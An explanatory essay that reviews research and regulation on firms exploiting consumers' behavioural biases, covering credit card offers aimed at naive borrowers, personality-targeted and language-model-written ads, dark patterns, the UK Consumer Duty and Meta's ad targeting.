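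Clicks and purchases are the worst evidence of what a customer endorses, and they are the evidence the shop has most of. Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for ranking social media posts, which gives 1 point for a predicted like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, adds points for the time the user will probably spend on the post, and subtracts points for things like clickbait. The formula has no term for whether the user will later be glad to have seen the post. A shop that ranks its messages by expected sales leaves out the same thing. It also can't cite Joan's midnight purchase as proof that she endorses buying at midnight, because that purchase is the behaviour in dispute.

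None of these signals is decisive, but when her budget, her night-time returns and her complaints all suggest the same thing, the shop has a fairly good idea of what she wants. It can also ask her, for example by offering her a setting one afternoon that stops promotions after ten at night. If she turns it on, the shop doesn't need a theory of her interests to know that the midnight countdown goes against her wishes. The setting does favour what Joan wants in the afternoon over what she wants at midnight, but only mildly, since she can still open the app at night and buy whatever she likes.

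Brown also sees some good in recommendations, which can lead people to question who they are, as long as users can control the recommendations and understand why they appear. This suggests that advice to wait would be better with an explanation, since an unexplained "sleep on it" from a shoe shop is slightly creepy. The shop could tell Joan that she sends back 70% of what she orders after eleven at night, and offer to hold the shoes at the discounted price until the morning. She would learn something about herself and lose nothing by waiting.

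### Questions for a firm

A firm that wants to know which side of the line a message falls on could ask the following.

- Would it still work if it told customers why they got it, and why at that moment?
- Does the model behind it predict what they want, or when they find it hardest to refuse?
- Which customers supply the extra sales, and how many of those sales do they undo within a month?
- Could they have the same offer tomorrow morning? If not, is there any reason other than that they might have thought better of it?
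- Have they asked for such messages, at a time when they weren't tempted?
- If software chose the message, has anyone checked these things since?

The price alert does well on these questions, while the midnight countdown does badly on nearly all of them. The mass countdown has problems with two, who the extra sales come from and why the offer can't wait. The theories disagree about which question matters most, but a firm can see that a message with several bad answers needs changing without settling that disagreement.

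The marketing code of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, is a model for advertising self-regulation in many countries. Under its general provisions, advertisers should be legal, decent, honest and truthful, and show social responsibility. They should not exploit consumers' lack of experience or knowledge, and should communicate relevant factors in a way, and at a time, that lets consumers take them into account. The timing requirement could support a complaint that the midnight countdown makes it hard for consumers to consider those factors, since it gives them only ten minutes, late at night.

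The wording on exploitation fits Joan less well. She has bought and returned dozens of pairs from this shop, so she is experienced and knows exactly what she is buying. Her resistance is low at midnight, but the wording doesn't mention resistance. A panel that judges complaints by looking at the advertisement would also struggle to tell the two countdowns apart, because both show the same clock and discount. It would have to ask the shop why Joan got hers at midnight.

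## Credit card offers aimed at people who misjudge their own borrowing

The American credit card market offers real examples of a problem similar to the invented one of Joan and her shoes. Researchers can study them because banks there long sold most of their cards by post. Many of the letters offered a very low opening interest rate, often zero, with much higher charges later. At the average rates in offers from 1999 to 2007, a customer with a $2,000 balance would pay about $250 a year in ordinary interest, or about $520 if the bank imposed its penalty rate for paying late. Each late payment also cost about $33.

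A card with a low introductory rate is a bargain for someone who clears the balance before the rate ends, but expensive for someone who plans to clear it and then doesn't. Economists call the second person naive, meaning that they mispredict their own behaviour. Naivety differs from impulsivity, because people with a strong present bias may know they have it and refuse the card or set up automatic payments. The bank earns most from people who don't anticipate the charges.

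### What the banks sent to whom

Each month, the market research firm Mintel paid more than 4,000 American households to hand over every credit card offer they received. Ru and Schoar used 1.3 million of these offers in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?* (2020). Their main analysis covers 849,672 offers from March 1999 to December 2007, before the financial crisis and a 2009 law on credit cards. Software read the scanned letters and recorded the terms, the page each appeared on and its type size.

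Almost every credit card offer letter stated the late fee somewhere, because US rules require a standard table of terms. But only 6% mentioned it on the front page or envelope, and the fees in those letters tended to be low. About 90% of the letters offering a 0% introductory rate mentioned that rate on the front.

Any seller puts the attractive terms first, so this practice alone is weak evidence of targeting. Ru and Schoar therefore compared households with different levels of education, a stand-in for financial sophistication, while holding income, age, household type, state and bank constant.

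| Feature of the offer | Overall | Households with a graduate degree, compared with those that did not finish high school |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee | $33.19 on average | $0.65 lower |
| Fee for exceeding the credit limit | $30.16 on average | $1.18 lower |
| Penalty interest rate | 26.13% on average | 0.28 points lower |
| Low opening rate | In 44% of offers | 4.8 points less common |
| Late fee on the front page | In 6% of offers | 2.6 points more common |

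The price differences are small, such as 65 cents on a late fee. The difference in presentation is large relative to how rarely banks put the fee on the front. Less-educated households also got offers whose back pages used harder language, and more "dominated" offers, which were worse on all 14 measured terms than another offer from the same bank. However, Ru and Schoar looked for the better offer within the same year and demographic group, so it may have gone to a similar household.

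Richer households got offers with higher late fees than poorer ones with the same education, and people with better credit scores got more of the delayed charges. This is the opposite of what we would expect if banks were simply serving less-educated people who are short of money and want cards that let them pay later. Ru and Schoar also argue that a bank selling delayed payment to people who want it would advertise the terms of the delay.

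Their other test uses increases in unemployment insurance, which make borrowers safer because people who lose their jobs can keep paying. In the year after a state raised its maximum benefits by 10% or more, the share of card offers there with low introductory rates rose by 12 percentage points, and late fees rose by about 90 cents. Banks also moved penalty rates off the front page slightly more often. Several of these changes were larger for less-educated households. Ru and Schoar conclude that banks know that customers who misjudge the cost of credit may default, and exploit them more when default is less likely. Ordinary competition for customers who had become less likely to default could explain some of this, but not why the back pages of offers to less-educated households became harder to read.

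The study is good evidence that banks treated people differently in ways that fit exploitation. It is weaker evidence that they intended to exploit anyone, because it contains no internal documents and a bank could have produced the same pattern by testing many letters and keeping the most profitable ones. It covers only what banks offered, so it cannot show who took the cards or what they ended up paying.

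### Sorting by taste and sorting by naivety

*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) shows that if a lender can tell which customers will often pay late, the effect on total welfare depends on why they pay late. The paper's example is a bank account with an overdraft. The version here uses a credit card instead and multiplies the dollar amounts by ten.

A lender with no competitors and no costs has two customers, Ruth and Dan. It sets an annual fee and a charge of up to $20 for each week that a payment is late. The card is worth $30 a year to Ruth if she always pays on time. Paying late is sometimes convenient, so the card is worth $45 with one week of lateness and $50 with two. More delay than that is of no use to her. If there is no late charge, she is late for two weeks. At $10 a week she is late for one, and at $20 a week she always pays on time.

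Dan values the card just as much as Ruth does and expects to use it in the same way. But he forgets bills, so he always pays two weeks later than he planned and gets no benefit from the extra time.

If the lender must make Ruth and Dan the same offer, its best choice is a late charge of $10 a week and an annual fee of $35. Ruth expects $45 of value and $10 of late charges, so $35 is the most she will pay up front. Dan expects the same and accepts, but he pays three weeks late and owes $30 in late charges. The lender collects $110 in all. If it charged nothing for lateness, it would collect $50 from each customer, or $100 in all. At $20 a week it would also collect $100, because neither customer would pay more than $30 up front and Dan alone would owe late charges, totalling $40.

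Now the lender learns which customer is which. It charges Ruth an annual fee of $50 and nothing for paying late. It charges Dan an annual fee of $30 plus $20 for each week he is late, and he accepts because he expects never to be late.

| | Same offer for both | Separate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's gain | $0 | $0 |
| Dan's gain | −$20 | −$40 |
| Lender's income | $110 | $120 |
| Total | $90 | $80 |

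Dan loses another $20 and the lender gains only $10, so $10 is lost overall. This happens because lateness costs this lender nothing, and any charge for it discourages people from using a convenience. Ruth gains a second week, worth $5 to her, but the higher charge leads Dan to give up the one week he would have planned, worth $15 to him. Raising the charge for Dan therefore does more harm than removing it for Ruth does good.

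Suppose instead that Dan has an irregular income and benefits from the extra weeks, so that the card is worth $105 to him with three weeks of lateness and $110 with four. Under the common offer he pays a total of $65 and gains $40. When the lender can identify him, it charges him $110 up front and lets him pay late for free. Dan loses his $40 gain, but the total rises from $150 to $160 because nobody avoids a useful delay any more. The lender can't make this offer to the forgetful Dan, who would never pay $110 in advance for lateness he doesn't expect. It can only collect from him through the late charge.

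With one customer of each kind, the lender would earn just as much by selling only to the Dan with the irregular income. If most customers were like him, it would sell only to them, and sorting customers would then get a card to people like Ruth, who would otherwise go without.

Heidhues and Kőszegi's main model concerns the size of the loan. A borrower who multiplies later costs by 0.8 will put off repaying $100 at any interest rate up to 25%, because $125 later feels like $100 now. If the borrower is naive, meaning they don't foresee this, the lender gains from lending more than the borrower can put to good use. If no one in a group is naive, the lender stops when the last dollar lent is worth a full dollar to the borrower. If half are naive, it keeps lending until the last dollar is worth only 87.5 cents, and if all are, 75 cents. Sorting borrowers by naivety therefore increases overlending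 to naive borrowers and reduces it to the others. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that the harm outweighs the benefit under a common assumption about how the value of extra money falls as people get more of it.

Sorting customers by naivety doesn't always reduce total welfare. Suppose careful customers limit their phone calls to avoid a charge that careless ones pay. A phone company that can tell them apart perfectly will stop charging the careful ones, and total welfare rises. If a car dealer sells useless rust-proofing to anyone who will take it, knowing who will take it leaves total welfare unchanged. But in Heidhues and Kőszegi's cases, sorting never makes some people better off without hurting others.

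### Competition and the customers who gain

Competition between lenders wouldn't remove the late charge. Under perfect competition, the lenders in the example return all their profit to customers, but as a sign-up bonus. If they make everyone the same offer, each customer gets a $20 bonus and still faces a late charge of $10 a week. A rival with no bonus and no late charge wouldn't attract Dan, because he expects to pay only $10 in charges and so thinks he is better off with the bonus. Ruth ends the year $55 ahead, and Dan ends it $35 ahead.

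If competing lenders can tell the two apart, Ruth gets a free card with no late charge, worth $50 to her. Dan gets a $40 bonus and a late charge of $20 a week, and ends up $30 ahead. Each customer is $5 worse off, and the lenders still make no profit. With other numbers, sorting can help naive customers under competition, because they no longer subsidise the careful ones.

Another defence of high late fees is that this subsidy pays for cheap cards and rewards for everybody else. Under the common competitive offer, Ruth gets a $20 bonus and pays $10 in charges, and Dan covers the difference. A ban on late charges would leave both customers with $50, so Ruth would lose $5 and Dan would gain $15. Ruth might reasonably complain, but the defence only works for a fee that everyone faces, because a lender that targets Dan takes the subsidy away from Ruth as well.

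In an earlier model of the credit market, Heidhues and Kőszegi found that prohibiting large penalties for putting off small repayments can raise welfare. Late payments do cost real lenders money, so a complete ban on penalties would go too far. Competition can also do harm. In *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*, they argue that profits from naive customers push the visible price of cards below cost, which draws in people who would be better off without a card.

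Competition may also be weaker when each firm keeps what it learns about its own customers to itself. Johnen (2015) finds this effect, and also finds that consumers would gain if all firms had the information. However, sharing it would reduce consumers' privacy, because every lender would learn which people forget their bills.

### When a platform knows what will look good

Heidhues and Kőszegi's lenders know something about the customer, while the platform in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) knows which products will look better to a customer than they are. The paper calls these products glossy. They may have attractive features that stand out, or costs that are hidden or come later. A card with a low opening rate fits this description fairly well.

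In the model, each product is either good or worthless. Only worthless products can be glossy, and the gloss wears off at a random time. A customer who keeps using a worthless product eventually gets bad news about it, but not while it is glossy. The customer knows all this, learns sensibly from experience, and pays a price equal to the product's expected value. The customer's only mistake is not realising that the platform has used data on similar people to find out which products are glossy.

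Suppose a good product is worth $1 per use, the customer thinks a new product has an even chance of being good, and a quarter of worthless products are glossy. The customer starts by paying 50 cents. If the product is glossy, no bad news arrives, and the customer takes this as a sign of quality. If the gloss lasts long enough, the price climbs towards 80 cents for a worthless product. When the customer thinks two products are equally promising, the platform therefore prefers the glossy one, and may prefer it even if the customer rates it slightly lower.

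If the gloss wears off quickly, the same knowledge helps the customer. The platform has little to gain from a product that will soon disappoint, so it offers one that it knows isn't glossy. In the example, such a product has a 57% chance of being good, and the customer starts by paying only 50 cents for it. The platform earns more in both cases, so a regulator cannot tell from its profits which is happening.

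Adding another product reduces the customer's expected welfare when gloss lasts and the platform already has many products that the customer finds hard to tell apart. This is because the extra product gives the platform one more chance of having something glossy to sell.

The model is theoretical and simplified. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform identifies gloss perfectly but learns nothing directly about quality, though they say that the main results survive if they relax this. Their customers are slow to learn, not impulsive. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, an article by his university's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi says that platforms can predict the mechanisms behind impulse buying and may use them for gain. This is plausible, but the model doesn't cover it. For credit cards, the model suggests looking at how long customers take to discover what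 a card costs. A zero rate lasting 15 months would preserve the gloss for longer than one lasting three.

### Who gains from being known

*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) argues more generally that algorithms predicting what people will buy, and at what price, are likely to help customers who are well informed and judge their own interests accurately, for example by offering them shirts and shoes that suit them. But people may also be willing to buy something because they are mistaken about it, and the predictions will reflect their mistakes as well as their tastes. Sellers can then use the predictions to sell people things of little value to them, or to overcharge them for things that do have value.

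In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says that charging some people more isn't necessarily bad, but that the harm is much larger when a customer pays more "just because I suffered from a greater cognitive bias than you do". Dan's late payments alone don't show the lender whether he has an irregular income or is forgetful. To tell, the lender would need other evidence, such as whether he pays within minutes of a reminder.

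Bar-Gill and colleagues recommend better disclosure, more transparency about what algorithms do, and in some cases direct regulation of their design. Disclosure may not be enough, because the banks stated their fees in the card letters as the rule required but kept them off the front page. Asking for consent to use personal data may not help much either. Heidhues and Kőszegi report from further work that naive customers agree too easily because they don't understand that the firm will use the information against them.

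In a 2026 reply to critics of their book on the subject, Bar-Gill and Sunstein also discuss the benefits of personalisation and the drawbacks of banning it. A bank that may not use data on late payments can't use it to exploit a customer who pays late, but it also can't use it to offer that customer a card with automatic payments already switched on.

There is some evidence that cardholders learn from experience. Ru and Schoar cite a study of more than four million card transactions, in which customers paid about $14 a month in fees on average, and these payments fell by about 75% over four years. That is a large improvement, but it is slow, and each new group of cardholders has to start again. Learning about one's own card is also different from learning why a firm offered it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if customers treated any unexpected recommendation as a sign of manipulation,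 the platform could not use its extra knowledge against them. But few people are that suspicious, and those who were would ignore helpful recommendations too.

### The UK's Consumer Duty

British financial regulation addresses this problem unusually directly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a Consumer Duty that requires financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

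The FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* treats seeking to exploit behavioural biases, such as people's tendency to overvalue immediate effects and undervalue later ones, as a clear sign of bad faith. It also lists burying key terms in documents that a firm knows customers are unlikely to read, and using algorithms in ways that could lead to consumer harm. A card issuer would have trouble defending a letter with a large zero on the front and the late charge on page four if it sent that letter to a customer because he tends to forget bills.

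The FCA's wording on bad faith leaves the bank some room to argue that its software chose the letter and that nobody was seeking to exploit anyone. Bad faith includes "seeking inappropriately to manipulate or exploit" customers, according to the rulebook passage quoted by the law firm Browne Jacobson, and this suggests a purpose. The bank would find it harder to defend itself under the rule on foreseeable harm, which depends on what a prudent firm could have predicted. Firms must also understand their customers' behaviour well enough to show that customers are getting the outcomes they could reasonably expect. Managers who avoid looking at who pays the late charges therefore can't use their ignorance as an excuse, though they could under a theory that makes manipulation depend on intent.

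The Duty doesn't oblige a firm to act only in the customer's interest, and customers remain responsible for their own decisions. Low opening rates and late fees are still legal. But the FCA encourages "positive friction", such as slowing down the purchase of a risky product, which might give Dan time to reconsider.

In July 2025 the FCA published research on how design affects customers' decisions. The FCA's *Digital design for financial products and services* (2025) states that no aspect of a firm's business may unfairly exploit consumers' behavioural biases. The regulator also reviewed how consumer credit firms win customers online and found that a digital platform's design can push customers in a particular direction, according to Mondaq's *FCA issues guidance on digital design in customers' online journeys*.

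In July 2026, Investment Week's *'Gloves are off' as FCA investigates 11 potential breaches of Consumer Duty* reported that the FCA was investigating 11 possible breaches and reviewing the Duty itself. The total does not show how many of the cases, if any, involve the exploitation of biases. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect action over them.

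## Field experiments with advertisements matched to personality

The card letters show what banks offered to whom, but not whether fitting an offer to the recipient changed anyone's mind. Testing this requires showing different messages to similar people and counting the sales. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tried this on Facebook in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three advertising campaigns, reaching about 3.7 million people in total, to see whether ads sell more when they suit the audience's personality.

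### Three campaigns on Facebook

Facebook let advertisers select users by what they had "liked", though not by personality. The researchers had a database of millions of users' likes and answers to a 100-question personality test. They worked out the average score of the people behind each like and picked the likes with the most extreme averages. Fans of "Stargate" and "Computers" therefore counted as introverts, and fans of "Making People Laugh" as extraverts. A single like gives a crude profile, and Matz and colleagues think a firm that used people's full histories could do better.

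The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women only. Some of the ads were meant for extraverts and others for introverts, and the researchers aimed both kinds at both audiences. The second campaign used the same design for a crossword app, with ads for people high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention.

The third experiment advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, whose likes suggested they were fairly introverted. It compared the company's usual ad ("Ready? FIRE! Grab the latest puzzle shooter now!") with a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?").

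| Per 100,000 people reached | Clicks, matched ad | Clicks, other ad | Sales or installs, matched ad | Sales or installs, other ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 330 | 331 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | 1,523 | 1,109 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 734 | 563 | 374 | 324 |

The paper's headline figures, up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, come from different campaigns. Women who saw a matching beauty ad were 54% more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. The whole campaign led to 390 purchases, and matching brought in roughly one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Matching was still worthwhile, because the advertising cost about £8 per purchase with matching ads and £13 with mismatched ones.

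For the crossword app, matching the ad to personality increased installs only among people low in openness. In that group, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the ad written for them, compared with 0.41% after seeing the other ad. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched ad, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

The puzzle game result is the hardest to interpret, because the researchers did not also test the two ads on a more extraverted audience. "Hard day?" may simply be a better line. Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that this doesn't fully explain the result, but the first two campaigns are better evidence because they used a crossed design.

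### Who Facebook showed the ads to

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook then chooses which members of it see the ad, favouring those it expects to respond. In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that this broke the random assignment that an experiment depends on. The women who saw one ad may have differed from those who saw the other, even within the same audience.

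An example with invented numbers shows how that could mislead. Half the Stargate fans often buy cosmetics online and half rarely do. Whichever ad they see, the frequent buyers buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000 and the others at 5. If Facebook happens to show the quiet ad to a group with 60% frequent buyers and the loud ad to a group with 40%, the quiet ad gets 14 purchases per 100,000 and the loud one gets 11. The quiet ad looks 27% better, even though the choice of ad had no effect on what anyone bought.

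Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The crossed design supports their reply. If Facebook had found better customers for the quiet ad among introverts and extraverts alike, the ad would have sold more to both groups, and that advantage would have cancelled out when the researchers compared matched with mismatched ads. Optimisation could have produced a false matching effect only if it had found better customers for the quiet ad among introverts and for the loud ad among extraverts.

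That could still happen by amplification. If introverts slightly prefer the quiet ad, a system that learns from early responses might show it to the introverts who like it most, making a small preference look large. The crossword campaign also reached groups of unequal size. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the ad written for them and only 8,926 saw the other. Unequal groups don't bias a percentage by themselves, but an even random split would not have produced them. The 2017 campaigns are therefore decent evidence that matching had some effect, but they are a poor guide to its size.

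Advertisers still face this problem. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that the platforms' own testing tools deliver each ad to a different mix of users, optimised for that ad, so a comparison of two ads mixes the effect of the content with the effect of the targeting. This may not matter to a seller, who pays for both together, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether psychologically fitted words are persuasive. If most of the extra sales came from delivery, then Facebook's software selected receptive people without using any theory of personality, much as the shoe shop's software selected Joan.

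### What the pooled evidence shows

In a meta-analysis, *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) combined 41 studies in which researchers predicted personality from online traces, tailored messages to personality, or did both. They found that online traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality and that tailored messages have negligible effects on behaviour. After they adjusted for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the combined effect was close to zero.

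An ad matched to personality can lose most of its advantage when the firm predicts personality poorly. Predicting 5% of the variation in a trait corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Suppose an ad sells 10% more to people one standard deviation above average on the trait, and that its advantage grows in proportion to the trait. People whose *predicted* scores are one standard deviation above average have actual scores that are, on average, only 0.22 standard deviations above it. Targeting them therefore increases sales by about 2%, before subtracting the cost of writing the extra ads.

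An effect that psychologists would dismiss as negligible can still be profitable in advertising when an ad reaches millions of people and costs almost nothing to show. In the beauty campaign, the effect of matching was a correlation of about 0.002, yet the advertising cost per sale fell by a third. For people who sell psychological targeting, the small average effect is a less serious problem than the finding that the effect shrinks towards zero in better studies, because matching can't be profitable if it has no effect.

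Other research has found more support for personalisation, but most of it does not test personality matching specifically. A meta-analysis by Yeo, Chu and Li, for example, covers personalised advertising in general. According to MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, they found a slight advantage, which came from people feeling that the ad was relevant to them and was much the same for all ages and both sexes.

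Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies of political ads matched to personality and compared their persuasiveness with and without a pop-up warning. The matched ads kept an advantage despite the warning. This gives less reason to hope that a line under Joan's clock, explaining why she sees it at midnight, would undo its effect. They also described the persuasive benefits of microtargeting as well established, but nine months later Perla and colleagues first published their estimate of close to zero. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as success, since it is easier to find a message persuasive than to act on it.

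*Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives. It found that matching worked better when it fitted a person's current context than when it fitted lasting differences between people. If this also holds for impulsive shoppers, a seller would gain more from noticing that Joan is tired tonight than from working out what sort of person she is. The tests were not about tired shoppers, however, so the result only hints at this.

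### Ads written by language models

Writing a separate ad for every type of customer used to cost more than a 2% gain was worth. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed most of that cost.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four studies with a total of 1,788 participants and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a person's psychological profile were more influential than untailored messages. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), this held even when participants knew an AI had written the messages, but the effect varied by trait and was stronger for openness and extraversion.

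*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human copywriters. In the first study, 400 Americans saw an ad for an invented phone, the Xphone. Every ad had the same picture and one of four one-line messages. A human and GPT-3.5 (already an old model) each wrote one message for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and be easily upset. Participants rated the ad and the phone on five-point scales, picked a favourite from all four messages, and only then took a personality test.

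Matching seemed to work for openness. People high in openness who saw the model's openness ad rated their intention to buy at 4.14 on average, against 3.69 for other people who saw it. Matching brought no measurable benefit for neuroticism. Anxious people who saw the model's neuroticism ad scored 3.77, below the 4.15 of everyone else, although the gap could be chance. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may become cautious when an ad touches on their anxieties. This result matters for the debate on exploitation because neuroticism is much closer to a weakness than openness is.

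The openness result is weaker than it looks because it compares different people's ratings of the same ad, and people high in openness may just rate ads more generously. The study also had no ordinary, untargeted ad for comparison. When all the participants, whatever their personality, chose among the four messages, they picked one of the two openness ads 58% of the time, so those may have been the better ads for most people. They chose the model's messages about as often as the humans' (51% to 49%).

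In the second study, the researchers used persuasion techniques that work on people in general instead of matching ads to personality. They showed 800 participants a pair of complete ads that used the same technique. One ad was human-made, and the other had text from a newer language model (GPT-5, Sonnet 4 or Llama 4) and an AI-generated picture.

| Technique | Preferred the AI ad | Preferred the human ad |
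|---|---|---|
| Authority (experts recommend it) | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Consensus (many people use it) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Cognition (rational reasons to buy) | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Scarcity (limited time or stock) | 51.5% | 48.5% |

Overall, 59% of participants preferred the AI ad, even though those who correctly identified it as AI-made were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose it.

Scarcity, the technique behind Joan's countdown, is the only one where the AI had no real advantage, and participants' comments showed a general distrust of urgency. This result doesn't show whether countdowns work, because both ads in the pair used scarcity. Participants were also paid 50 pence to spend two minutes carefully comparing phone ads, which put them in a good position to notice a sales trick. They might be less alert late at night, looking at a pair of shoes they had saved.

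### A strong message leaves little to add

Several larger studies suggest that personalisation adds little once a message is good. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and cites a study of 77,000 participants in which personalisation was ineffective. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports some smaller successes, but says large studies have found little benefit from microtargeting over strong generic prompts. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* covers an experiment in which matching a model's rhetoric to people's party loyalties did not consistently make it more persuasive, possibly because the messages were already highly persuasive.

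This makes sense if the reasons that persuade one person mostly persuade others too. A good ad for a warm coat mentions that it is warm, and rewriting the ad for an extravert may replace that reason with a weaker one about parties.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also found, in two experiments on donation appeals, that messages personalised for the wrong person did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one experiment. A firm whose profiles capture 5% of the variation in personality will misjudge many people, and its losses with them may offset its gains with the rest.

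Personalisation may still be effective in some cases. Many of the experiments tailored messages only to demographics or opinions, and *Personalized to Persuade* reports Teeny and Matz's argument that such tailoring should not help unless those characteristics matter psychologically to people. They expect tailoring to personality and moral values to work better. MIT Sloan describes experiments on political messages in which the benefit of microtargeting varied substantially between two policies, so an average may hide cases where it works well. Research on personalisation with language models is also limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly used it.

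The shop fits the timing of its countdown to Joan, not the wording, and the experiments on personality matching don't test the effect of timing. She would therefore still have reason to worry even if matching words to personality turned out to be useless. A firm can fail completely at writing ads for introverts and still be very good at finding the hour when a particular customer is most likely to buy.

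### Who is susceptible

In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies research on behaviour to public policy, reviewed evidence on whether some groups give way more than others when a shop puts the same pressure on everyone. The review, for the advice charity Citizens Advice, covered 20 design practices, including countdown-style scarcity claims, default settings and one-click purchases.

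The theory was well developed. According to the review, people are likely to be more prone to present bias when they are preoccupied with worries, when strong emotions influence their decisions, or when they struggle with planning and self-control. Grief, debt and mental illness can all put people in such a state.

For eight of the 20 practices, the reviewers found no study of whether vulnerable consumers suffer more. They found one study of people with disabilities and none of people with learning difficulties.

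In a Citizens Advice survey, 26% of consumers said they had signed up for a subscription by accident. The figure was 46% both among people with mental health problems and among people receiving Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. These large differences are a good reason to worry, but they don't show that the same web page has a stronger effect on these groups. People who are short of money may try more free trials, or be more likely to notice and remember an unwanted £8 charge.

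An experiment can separate these explanations by showing everyone the same page. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, testing a range of dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. They found strong evidence that people in all groups are susceptible, and only weak evidence that income, education or age makes much difference. The designs were less effective when paying took an extra step. Zac and colleagues infer that consumers are most exposed when a seller stores their payment details and they can buy with a single click. This fits with present bias, since typing in a card number brings the cost forward and gives the buyer a moment to think.

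If nearly everyone is susceptible, a rule that protects only listed groups doesn't prevent most of the harm. Zac and colleagues take their results as some support for broad restrictions. A ban on misleading buttons also doesn't require firms to identify vulnerable people by collecting data that critics don't want them to have.

People who are equally susceptible can still be harmed unequally. If a page tricks one in five rich people and one in five poor people into a £40 subscription, the experiment records no difference between them, even though only the poor people go without groceries. A general ban can be combined with extra protection, such as easier refunds for people in financial difficulty.

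Similar groups can also contain very different individuals. If one person in five, at every age and income, accepts a pushy offer 60% of the time and everyone else accepts it 10% of the time, each age and income group has an acceptance rate of 20%, and a researcher who compares the groups finds no difference. A shop with a year of purchase records can still identify many of the people who accept 60% of the time. Researchers can easily ask about age, income and education, but these are poor indicators of impulsivity and don't show whether someone is tired or grieving.

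### How much is known about impulsive consumers

Claims about impulsive consumers often sound equally well established when the evidence behind them is very different.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Impulsive people are not immune to designs that work on people in general | Experiments on the general public (Zac and colleagues), which did not sort people by impulsivity |
| People with less self-control pay a larger share of their spending in bank charges | A correlation between bank records and a survey question |
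| People who buy impulsively use "buy now, pay later" more | Correlations, mostly from surveys, cited by George and R |
| One-click buttons do most harm to people with weak control over their impulses | Neither: a hypothesis of the Behavioural Insights Team |
| Casino ads matched to a gambler's personality would draw in problem gamblers | Neither: a warning by Matz and colleagues, whose own ads tested extraversion and openness |

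The correlations have several possible explanations. Impulsive people may choose to pay later, paying later may make people buy more impulsively, or a shortage of money may lead to both. A lender's policy should depend on which explanation is right. If the payment option causes the impulsive buying, slowing down the sign-up would help, but if impulsive people would otherwise use a credit card, it might only move the debt to the card. George and R propose a pause before "buy now, pay later" sign-ups and an explanation of why a customer is seeing an offer, and they accept that both ideas need trials.

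To test the midnight countdown directly, researchers would first measure customers' impulsivity, preferably with both a questionnaire and a delay-discounting task, since the two often disagree. The shop would then send the countdown to a random half of these customers, at noon to some and at midnight to others, and send the rest the same discount without a deadline. Researchers would compare sales, and returns over the following month, between impulsive and patient customers. If the impulsive customers bought far more when the countdown came at midnight and returned much of it, that would be experimental evidence for what critics suspect. If both groups bought and returned about the same amount, the countdown might still be a bad way to treat customers, but their impulsivity would have little to do with why.

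## Facebook's advertising system, insecure teenagers and scam advertisements

Leaked documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show some of what its staff knew about people who might respond to an ad because they felt low or were easy to deceive. In 2017 a newspaper reported that Facebook had told an advertiser about teenagers' insecurities. In 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them. The dispute about teenagers is mainly over whether advertisers could target vulnerable people. Scammers didn't need to do this themselves, because Meta's software found people who would click on their ads.

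### The document about teenagers' moods

The Australian's *Facebook targets 'insecure' young people* (2017), which started the dispute, described a 23-page internal Facebook document about users as young as 14. According to SFist (2017), two of the company's Australian executives wrote it, reportedly for a pitch to a major Australian bank. The document listed feelings such as "defeated", "stupid", "useless" and a "failure". BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* adds that Facebook's algorithms inferred such feelings from what young people posted and whom they interacted with, and that advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

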